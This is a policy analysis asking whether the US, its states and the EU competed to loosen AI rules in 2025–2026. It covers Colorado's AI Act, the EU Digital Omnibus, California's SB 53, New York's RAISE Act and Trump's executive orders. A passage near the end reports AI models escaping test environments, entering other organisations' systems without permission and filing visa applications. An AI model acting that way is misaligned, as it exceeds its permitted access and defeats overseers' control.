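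In September the NTIA directed some of the remaining money to homes without service and put off guidance on other uses until it knew how much serving those homes would cost. The steps it planned could take up to 277 days, about nine months, based on figures in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). Also in September, senators from both parties pressed the agency for an answer on the funds, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

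California accepted $1.4 billion from the programme in November. Neenan (2026) reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that the state's dispute with Washington over the terms concerned telecoms rules such as net neutrality. The money was for building networks, which the order's AI condition did not cover, so the fact that California got it doesn't mean that Washington had dropped the threat.

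States that wanted the money had reason to be cautious while they waited, even if the threat was never carried out. The White House also intervened privately in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). These interventions may have achieved more than the formal process, though they leave little public evidence. Both the threat and the private interventions were coercion as defined earlier, applied by Washington to its own states.

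### Why pre-emption fits the race model badly

Trump wanted a federal limit on how strict state AI rules could be, whereas the traditional remedy for a race to the bottom among states is a federal minimum. Such a limit is useful only if some states would otherwise exceed it. A government that expected states to undercut one another could have waited for their AI rules to weaken, but dozens of states were still considering AI bills in April 2026, according to Axios.

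Most state AI laws, like the EU's AI Act, regulate products, so a developer in Texas that sells hiring software to a Colorado employer has to consider Colorado's law. A state can therefore regulate AI without driving out many developers, especially if few are based there.

The stronger economic argument for pre-emption is that states may regulate too much. Suppose a state with 2% of the country's customers passes a safety rule that costs developers $100 million, and they spread the cost evenly over all their customers. The state's residents pay $2 million. If the rule is worth $5 million to them, they will support it, although the country pays 20 times that. Trump's complaint about states regulating beyond their borders is a version of this argument. The argument depends on how much the rule benefits the other 98% of customers. If developers sell the safer product everywhere and people elsewhere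 value it equally, the rule's benefits are worth $250 million nationally, more than its $100 million cost.

Pre-emption could still be part of a race between countries. Every state benefits if America stays ahead of China, whether or not that state's own laws slow developers, so a state legislature has little reason to consider the national lead when it writes a law. A federal government that cares about the lead might then have to restrain the states. This argument from strategic rivalry is the most coherent case for the order. But it holds only if state laws noticeably slow American developers, and Trump gave no estimate of how much they do. Colorado's law dealt with decisions such as mortgages, university admissions and hiring. It might have made banks slower to adopt AI, but it would have had little effect on who built the most capable model first.

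The complaint about 50 sets of rules also doesn't explain why the national standard had to be "minimally burdensome", since one strict federal law would have replaced the patchwork too. MultiState noted that there was no federal framework to replace state laws when Trump signed the order. Displacing them then would have left many uses of AI covered only by general laws on matters such as fraud and discrimination.

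### Colorado and the competition for business

States compete for AI investment, above all for data centres, but a state can offer a data centre tax breaks, land and electricity while regulating the models that run inside it. Trump's order also treated the two subjects separately. He told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on data centres, except through general permitting reforms, so states would have stayed free to attract data centres or turn them away. Competition for data centres would affect AI laws only if investors saw those laws as a sign that a state was hostile to the industry.

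Colorado is the best place to look for that effect because it passed one of the strictest AI laws in the country and then retreated. Its 2024 Act covered AI used in important decisions about people. If a bank used software to score mortgage applicants, both the bank and the software's developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The Act also required annual assessments of the system's effects.

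Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the Act with stated "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). After attempts to amend it failed in 2025, legislators moved its start date from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but still requires companies to disclose information and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

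Some of the evidence points to competition for investment. Many people in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. In an announcement summarised in MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026), the governor's office said the new law would help keep Colorado "a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship". The old law also covered some activity that could move to another state. A developer selling in Colorado could not avoid the law by moving, but an employer that used AI to choose staff could have opened its next office in Utah instead.

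Data centres explain little here, though, because the Act governed decisions about Coloradans and would not have made servers in Denver more expensive to run. The industry's warning was general, and companies had an interest in making it whether or not they planned to leave. Polis also called the new law "a model for the rest of the country", as quoted in 710 KNUS's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation*. Governors often talk like this at signings, but a state that hoped to win business with lighter rules would not want its neighbours to copy them.

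Federal pressure fits the details better. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the Act, and on 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. The department argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcome between races or sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. One of its lawyers added that America had to remove such barriers to succeed in the AI race, but the legal claim would have been the same without a foreign rival. A federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a commercial website that is the only source for that detail.

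Polis signed the replacement 20 days after the department stepped in. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reported that the new law left out the diversity exemption and the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The federal government had attacked both provisions, so their removal is what one would expect if federal pressure shaped the law.

But legislators were already working to meet the June deadline, and Polis had been asking them to revise the Act for two years, since before Trump returned to office. The rewrite had broad support in both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributed the change to scrutiny from both the federal government and the governor, which seems right.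 Pressure from Polis and the industry made some retreat likely, and the lawsuit probably sped it up and influenced what legislators cut. Fear of losing business may have helped persuade them, but no company is on record as leaving Colorado or cancelling a project because of the Act.

### The five tests applied to Washington and the states

The order of events is evidence against the idea that Washington was matching a rival. The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 and the Action Plan came out in July, but the European Commission did not propose loosening the AI Act until November. Britain had postponed a bill and the Commission had dropped its liability proposal by July, but the White House mentioned neither. The more relevant change was at home, where states had begun to pass their own AI laws, such as Colorado's in 2024.

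In public documents, the administration repeatedly referred to a race but did not estimate the delay or expense caused by any particular state law. When officials had to make a legal case, they objected to bias and deception in AI, as Trump had in his attacks on "woke" AI since 2023. Internal papers might contain a more serious analysis of China, but on the published evidence, domestic ideology and the companies' wish for relief explain the choice of targets better than foreign governments' actions do.

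Competition for investment also explains the campaign poorly, because a developer that left the United States would still have had to follow state laws to sell there. Strategic rivalry explains it somewhat better, since American developers have more customers in the United States than Chinese ones do, so the laws burden them more. But many of the laws Trump wanted to remove covered how businesses use AI, which has little to do with who leads in building it.

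After the order, the White House let the list of state laws run more than a month late, which was strange if it believed those laws endangered the country's lead in AI. Axios offered an ordinary explanation, that agencies had little time to devise new policies that would survive in court.

Colorado, California and New York all had Democratic governors and faced the same threats from Washington, but they responded differently. Colorado, whose governor had disliked its law from the start, cut it back, while California and New York adopted new laws on frontier models in 2025. If states were racing to attract AI companies, California should have been the most reluctant to regulate, because it had the most to lose as the home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

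## The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing much of the AI Act, the largest body of AI rules that any of the three governments had. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, amended the proposal and adopted it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. In Brussels, an "omnibus" is usually a bill that amends several laws at once. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the postponed rules would have applied.

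### Staggered duties and late standards

The AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Bans on the most harmful uses of AI came first, in February 2025, and duties on developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The rules on high-risk AI systems came last. Stand-alone systems for listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit and biometric identification, had to comply from 2 August 2026, while AI that works as a safety part of a product the EU already regulates, such as a medical device, had until 2 August 2027. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check data quality, document how the system works, make human oversight possible, and make the system accurate and secure.

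The Act sets out these requirements in general terms and relies on technical standards for the detail. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications must check its data for bias, but the Act does not specify which tests to run. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards that should specify them. A company that follows an approved standard can use it to show compliance, instead of proving separately that it meets each requirement. The standards were still being written in September 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), a legal analysis by Vera Lúcia Raposo. She doubts that one set of standards can suit hospitals, police forces and schools.

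Late standards did not make a postponement legally necessary. In her newsletter post *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli pointed out that the standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. The Act does need enforcement bodies in each country, and many member states were late in setting them up. Caroli thought this was the bigger problem, which would mean that some of the governments that voted for the delay had helped to cause it.

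### From the Draghi report to the proposal

The demand to loosen the AI Act grew out of a wider campaign against red tape. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published his report on European competitiveness. He wrote that excessive regulation "can hinder the competitiveness of EU companies compared to other blocs" (quoted in Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament). He argued that rules pile up, which raises the cost of compliance, keeps new firms out of markets and so lowers productivity. He wanted the EU to simplify its laws in general and to treat small and medium-sized firms more gently. Draghi was comparing Europe with its rivals, but he wrote before Trump's election, so the American repeal of January 2025 cannot have prompted him.

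The Commission turned this into a programme on 11 February 2025, when it published a plan called *A Simpler and Faster Europe* and promised a series of omnibus bills, with a digital one due late that year. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) traces the programme to Draghi, an earlier report by Enrico Letta on the single market, and von der Leyen's guidelines for her second term. The digital package was the seventh omnibus. Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* (2025) lists bills on sustainability and defence among the earlier ones and gives the overall target as a 25% cut in administrative burdens. The programme started with environmental reporting, so it was not designed to match anyone's AI rules, although Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025) noted that the EU had weakened some environmental laws after complaints from business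 and the American government.

National leaders, meeting as the European Council, called for further simplification in March, June and October 2025. In October they specifically asked for a digital package.

Industry pressed for changes to the AI Act itself. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE wrote in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it had led calls for a simpler Act since early 2025 and had published detailed recommendations that June. In July a group of European chief executives asked the Commission in an open letter to "stop the clock" on the Act, but the Commission refused the same month.

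The Commission seemed to rule out a delay until shortly before it proposed one. On 10 November Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft would merge the EU's data laws but leave the AI Act's timetable unchanged. Nine days later the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules by up to 16 months. The report suggests that the postponement was added late to a bill that officials had been preparing for months, though the draft it described may already have been out of date.

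In between, the Commission had asked for comments on the digital package and received 513. According to Niestadt, several business groups wanted later dates for the high-risk rules, while campaign groups and individual citizens opposed a delay. Small and medium-sized companies asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. The AI start-ups represented in EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) were closer to the large firms, arguing that the Act's timetable was too ambitious and that the standards were unlikely to be ready.

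Euronews reported on the day of the proposal that France and Germany had already welcomed its AI provisions. The Commission could therefore expect support from the EU's two largest economies, though this does not prove that either government had asked for the provisions.

### What the Commission proposed and what became law

The Council and Parliament settled their negotiating positions in March 2026. They had hoped to agree in late April but disagreed over AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and reached a deal on 7 May. The table compares the original Act, the proposal and the final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026). In the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system or has one developed, and a "deployer" uses one in its work.

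| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Proposal, November 2025 | Regulation 2026/1744 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other aids are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the same confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
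| AI in machinery | The Act's high-risk rules apply directly | No exemption | Machinery law applies instead, with matching requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| Smaller firms | Relief for small and medium-sized firms | Some relief extended to somewhat larger firms | As proposed, with some additions |
| Sensitive personal data for bias checks | Providers of high-risk systems may use it | All providers and deployers may use it | As proposed, but only where strictly necessary |
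| AI literacy | Companies must ensure that staff know enough about AI | Governments encourage companies to train staff | Companies must support staff in learning, but need not guarantee a level |
| Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk despite their sensitive area | Providers must register them publicly | No registration | Registration with less information |
| The Commission's AI Office | Oversees general-purpose models and some systems built on them | Also oversees AI in the largest online platforms, with powers to be defined later | Similar scope, with its powers set out in the law |
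| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

Parliament and Council replaced the Commission's conditional timetable with fixed dates. Under the Commission's proposal, the rules for hiring software would have applied from 1 September 2027 if the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 March that year. Members of Parliament wanted fixed dates for predictability, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reported. The dates they chose were the latest the Commission had proposed, so companies get the longest delay on offer even if the standards are finished early.

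For some systems the delay will last much longer than 16 months. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, its provider does not have to comply until the provider significantly changes the system's design. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on sale unchanged for years without meeting the requirements, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to meet them from the start. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Developers update software often, so many will lose this exemption quickly, depending on which changes regulators treat as significant.

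The machinery exemption was not in the Commission's proposal. Without it, the maker of a factory robot whose AI stops the arm when a person comes near would have had to comply with both the machinery law and the AI Act. Now only the machinery law applies, and the Commission must add AI requirements to it that give a consistent level of protection. Business groups had asked for the same exemption in every sector with its own product safety law, but only machinery got it. For other products, the Commission can waive individual requirements of the Act where another EU law already protects people equally well.

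The relief for smaller firms now covers "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm. They can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and their maximum fines are lower. A large company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small mid-cap, the limit is now the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €100 million risks a fine of up to €3 million instead of €15 million.

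The rule on bias data addresses the difficulty of testing for discrimination without personal data that EU privacy law normally restricts. For example, finding out whether a hiring tool rejects more applicants from one ethnic group requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity. The Commission wanted to let any provider or deployer use such data to detect and correct bias. The EU's data protection authorities asked for strict limits, and the final text allows it only if other methods, including the use of artificial data, would not work. The company must also keep the data from outsiders and delete it afterwards. Although the change removes a restriction on companies, it is hard to count as a loosening because its purpose is to help them avoid discrimination.

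AI literacy is a clearer case, because the Commission proposed to repeal a duty to ensure it that had applied to companies since February 2025. Parliament and Council kept a milder duty, which undercuts the Commission's savings estimate. The Commission expected the whole proposal to save at most €429.5 million a year, and more than half of that, about €223 million, came from dropping the original duty.

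The final law is stricter than the original Act in two areas. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order a company to give access to its systems, and impose fines. It can also penalise a company that refuses to cooperate by up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of refusal. The Commission had planned to define these powers in later legislation.

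Parliament pushed for the new bans. Michael McNamara, one of its two lead negotiators, called the ban on "nudification" apps a key part of Parliament's mandate, as quoted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* linked that ban to the scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. The bans cover realistic sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented, and all child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it designed a system to make such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and the provider has no reasonable safeguards.

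Parliament approved the compromise on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*). The compromise had less support than Parliament's negotiating position, which passed in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*).

### A rollback or a cosmetic change

Many campaign groups saw the omnibus as deregulation, although a Commission official told reporters in November that "simplification is not deregulation", as Cyprus Mail reported. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, calls the law a rollback of safeguards before they apply. The groups object that people affected by AI in workplaces, schools, policing and welfare will wait longer for protection, and that the public register will contain less information about systems companies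 have judged not to be high-risk, which makes those judgements harder to check. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Euronews that the original proposal was deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech".

AlgorithmWatch argues that the machinery law, which is about physical safety, was not written for machines that set the pace of work or monitor workers. The AI Act still lists systems for managing workers as high-risk, which limits the loss of protection, but it may be unclear which law governs such a system once it is built into a machine.

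The groups worry most about the precedent that companies can get a law reopened before it applies, and so use the years after its adoption to try again to weaken it. This worry has some basis, since DIGITALEUROPE described the delay as a pause during which Parliament and Council could assess where the Act needs improving, and the Commission is conducting a wider review of digital law that could lead to more changes. Whether the postponement was a step towards repeal will be clearer in December 2027, when the EU either applies the rules or moves the date again.

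Raposo made the opposite complaint on Verfassungsblog. She thinks the Act overregulates, and called the changes "more cosmetic than real". Providers that could not comply because they had no standard to follow may still have none in 2027, and start-ups that did not know which assessment their product needed may still not know. The amendments let one body check a product under several EU laws at once, but she points out that few bodies are qualified to do so. An academic commentary published by Jean-Monnet-Saar similarly contrasted the political talk of less regulation with piecemeal technical changes that even specialists struggle to interpret.

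Both complaints can be true, and together they suggest that the law gives up too much for what it achieves. Someone rejected by a biased hiring tool in 2027 loses a protection she would have had under the old timetable. The company that made the tool gains time but, if Raposo is right, little clarity about what it will eventually have to do.

AlgorithmWatch also warns that the EU risks reinforcing a "race to the bottom" in digital regulation worldwide. This warning is about how other governments will respond to the EU, so it could come true even if the EU was not responding to them.

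### Why the Commission changed its mind

The EU's official reason for the delay, given in the final text, is that standards, guidance and national authorities were late, which would have raised compliance costs too much to justify keeping the August 2026 date. This is a common shock, because a Commission with no foreign rivals would have faced the same missing standards. It is the best explanation for why the EU postponed the high-risk rules at all.

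The missing standards explain less about the rest of the law, since they were no reason to drop the literacy duty or stop registration. Caroli noted that the Commission could have changed the dates alone in a separate bill, which might have passed in a couple of months. Instead, the Commission put the delay into a larger package, so the urgent change depended on agreement about many others, and the law only just arrived in time.

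The standards were already behind schedule in July 2025, when the Commission turned down the chief executives' request for a delay. It may have refused because promising a delay early would have given the standards bodies and member states less reason to hurry. By November little time was left, and keeping the date had become riskier. But pressure from national leaders and industry had grown over the same months, so the timing doesn't show whether the Commission changed its position because of that pressure or because of the late standards.

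The case that the EU was competing with other governments rests mainly on its talk of competitiveness. In the memorandum explaining its proposal, the European Commission wrote that simplification would help Europe "strengthen its position as the AI continent" and that the proposal was in line with policies "to make the EU a global leader in AI". But the memorandum does not mention the United States, China, Britain or any other rival, nor any foreign rule that Europe should match or investment that it had lost. In the Commission's factsheet on the whole package, *Simpler EU digital rules and new digital wallets to save billions* (2025), the promise to help companies "compete globally" concerns the data measures.

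The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, which might have been more specific. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no alternatives that it could meaningfully compare. Within months, however, Parliament produced an alternative by replacing the flexible timetable with fixed dates.

The savings that the Commission did estimate are small. They come to at most €429.5 million a year, about 0.05% of the €791 billion that Europe's information and communications industry added to the economy in 2022, and companies in other industries would share them. Savings of this size would not close a gap with American or Chinese AI companies. But the estimate covers administrative costs and leaves out losses from products that companies delay or abandon because they are unsure of the rules. Those losses could be larger, and the Commission does not seem to have published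 a figure for them.

There is clearer evidence of lobbying. According to Niestadt, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large American technology companies, asked for fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 instead of dates tied to standards. The law uses those dates, but they were already in the proposal as final deadlines, and members of Parliament had their own reason to want certainty. The association also wanted a one-year grace period for marking AI-generated content and got four months. European telecoms companies wanted the high-risk rules to apply only a year after the standards were in place, and small business groups also wanted the dates tied to the standards, but neither group got what it wanted. The industry won the delay, but no single group set its terms.

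American pressure explains the details of the law less well. Washington did not name the AI Act in its public trade threats in 2025, and the law gives American companies no special treatment. Its extra relief goes to small and mid-sized firms, while the AI Office's new powers fall mainly on the largest platforms and model developers, most of which are American. Those companies may prefer one regulator in Brussels to 27 national ones, but a Commission trying to please Washington is unlikely to have accepted stronger inspection powers over America's biggest technology firms, or a ban prompted by Elon Musk's chatbot. The delay does help American companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe, and some officials may have seen that as an advantage.

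Ursula von der Leyen was president of the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 and when it proposed to postpone it, so a change of leader can't explain the reversal as it does in Washington. Her priorities had changed by 2024, before the United States loosened its AI policy. Most likely, the missing standards made some delay hard to avoid, and the simplification programme and its supporters in industry turned that delay into a broader revision.

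### Whether leaving Europe would have helped

Postponing the high-risk rules would be an odd way to attract investment, because it gives a developer very little reason to choose Europe over another location. The Act largely regulates products, so a developer that leaves Europe but still sells there remains bound by it, and an American developer that opens an office in Paris takes on no extra duty for its European sales.

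Some of those who voted for the law nevertheless believed that companies were leaving. Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's negotiations alongside McNamara, said it must become simpler to build technology companies in Europe "and to stay in Europe", as quoted by the European Parliament. She could be right about the AI Act in one respect, because a start-up that launches in the United States and enters the European market later avoids the Act in its first years, when it has the least money to spend on compliance.

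The better reply to the mobility argument is that the rules burden European companies at home, whether or not anyone moves. To take invented figures, suppose compliance costs €500,000 per product, regardless of sales. A European start-up with €5 million in revenue, all from the EU, would spend 10% of it on compliance, while an American competitor with worldwide revenue of €100 million would spend 0.5%. The effect depends on the real cost. The Commission's original impact assessment put the maximum at €10,000, or 0.2% of the start-up's revenue, though the Commission has since said that several costs could be higher, according to Niestadt.

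Companies that use high-risk AI also have duties, which depend more on location. A manufacturer that uses AI to choose and supervise workers must follow the Act at a factory in Germany but not at one in Turkey. Because such a company could avoid these duties by building outside the EU, competition for investment is a more plausible motive for loosening them. But wages, energy and access to customers matter far more in choosing a factory site than the cost of documenting a recruitment system.

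Reducing costs for domestic companies counts as competing to regulate less only if lighter rules abroad are the reason. Draghi's comparison with "other blocs" is the closest thing to that reason in the documents. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called the omnibus a step forward but said that simplification alone would not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. It asked for public bodies to favour European suppliers, which would help them compete with American companies more directly than a delay that applies to both.

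Strategic rivalry is an even weaker explanation. The Commission postponed rules on how employers, banks and manufacturers use AI, but it did not raise the threshold of computing power above which a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk and its developer takes on extra duties. Raising it would have helped companies that train the most capable models, and an industry group complained to Euronews that the Commission had missed the chance to do so.

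## AI rules tightened in 2025 and 2026

While governments were loosening some AI rules, several were also tightening others, mostly for developers of frontier models. If governments were competing to regulate less, such cases should be rare, and a government that tightened its rules while its rivals kept theirs light should soon have reversed the change. Binding rules are much stronger evidence against such a race than voluntary ones, because companies can ignore a voluntary measure if they think it would put them at a disadvantage.

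### Laws that bind developers

California, New York and the EU placed legal duties on developers of frontier models. The table compares California's SB 53, the final version of New York's RAISE Act, and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | September 2025 | December 2025 | 2024 |
| Duties start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
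| Core duty | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | Much the same | Document each model and summarise its training data; for the most capable, also test for serious risks and reduce them |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

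Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations must publish a plan for managing such risks. Biden's order, which Trump revoked eight months before SB 53 was signed, also used 10^26 operations as its general threshold. The EU applies its stricter duties from 10^25 operations, a tenth as much computing.

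California passed SB 53 even though it had more AI companies to lose than any other state, but competition may still have influenced the law's content. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. SB 53 instead requires them to write and follow their own safety plans. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had accepted federal or European safety arrangements as complying with California's rules too.

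In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on a text much closer to California's milder law before she signed it. New York may have been competing with California, or may only have wanted to spare companies two sets of paperwork. It still gained a law where it had none, and Hochul signed it about a week after Trump issued Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version but wanted a federal law.

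The EU's duties began on schedule, a month after the Commission refused the chief executives' request to "stop the clock", but models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission could not fine anyone for the first year. Most large developers signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

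The EU had adopted these duties in 2024 and only had to leave them in place, so they are weaker evidence against a race to deregulate than a new law would be. But they applied mainly to American companies and took effect in the same month that Trump threatened tariffs over other European digital rules. The Commission could easily have presented a delay as simplification, as it did for high-risk systems that November.

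### Fear of hacking and the June order

The Trump administration changed course in 2026, after Anthropic judged its new model, Mythos, too dangerous to release publicly, largely because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos helped inspire a draft executive order on AI safety, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026).

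Trump was due to sign the draft AI executive order on 21 May, with AI executives invited to the Oval Office, but he cancelled the event. He said, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and that he did not want to get in the way (Fortune, 2026). Twelve days later he signed a nearly identical text (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The main change was a shorter period for the government to examine a new model. The draft allowed up to 90 days and the signed order allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. Fortune reported that others had expected more than 30.

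The order was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government networks, uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Early access is meant to let hospitals, banks and utilities find and fix their weaknesses before attackers have a similar tool.

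The order binds federal agencies, but every step is voluntary for AI developers. Trump also stated that the section does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models. OpenAI and Anthropic already gave NIST early access, so the main changes for them were the NSA's role and the government's say over early users.

Even so, the length of the review could matter in a race. Suppose an American developer releases its models six months before a Chinese rival can match them. A 30-day government review before each release would cut its public lead to about five months, and a 90-day review would cut it to about three. The lead would not keep shrinking with each release, because the company can train its next model while officials test the current one.

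Security fears and rivalry with China had opposite effects on the order. Concern about Mythos led to the policy being sent to Trump, but he refused to sign it, citing America's lead. He signed after the review period was shortened. The companies' lobbying may have contributed as much to that change as competition with China, since they would have wanted to release their models quickly in any case.

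The administration also asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share unreleased models with Britain's AISI, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The June order gave officials no power to forbid such sharing, but a company that sells to the federal government or hopes to avoid new laws has good reason to take such a request seriously.

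### The September accord and the demand for reports

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. A committee of the company's board receives their reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

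The accord imposed no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law might eventually make sense. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the way to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

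Outside experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation against the freedom to innovate. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of self-policing. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" among developers would reduce the harm. That race between companies could continue even if governments were not competing.

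Trump still saw AI as a race between countries. Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle" the technology and said the United States was leading "by a lot". He described a contest with China in which there would be no second place. He also suggested that investment in data centres could be forced overseas, but he attributed that risk to local opposition to construction, not to safety rules.

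AI incidents and a November election had changed the situation in the US. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Voters in both parties were worried about AI and the data centres behind it. Rugaber and colleagues described the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears. The effects of the incidents and the election are hard to separate, because the incidents gave voters more reason to care about AI.

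The next step sounded much more like regulation. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after Trump's preferred term for AI, told companies that they had to report and fix security incidents involving their models. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, none of which the department had processed.

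Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the task force's demand for reports a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. It is doubtful that the demand is binding, since the task force did not specify any penalty or means of enforcement, whereas Biden had based his reporting duty on the Defense Production Act. Trump had let Biden's planned quarterly reports lapse in January 2025, and 21 months later his own officials wanted different information from the same companies. Biden's officials would have learned about large training runs in advance, while the task force would hear about a model after something had gone wrong.

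The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. It asked Trump's science advisers for a report on AI risks but discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In November it considered how to get critical industries to report attacks carried out with AI, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The work would then fall on the victims of attacks as well as on developers.

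### Bills in Congress

In Washington, only Congress was drafting rules that would clearly bind developers. In September, Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were negotiating a bill for the most advanced models with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Companies would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

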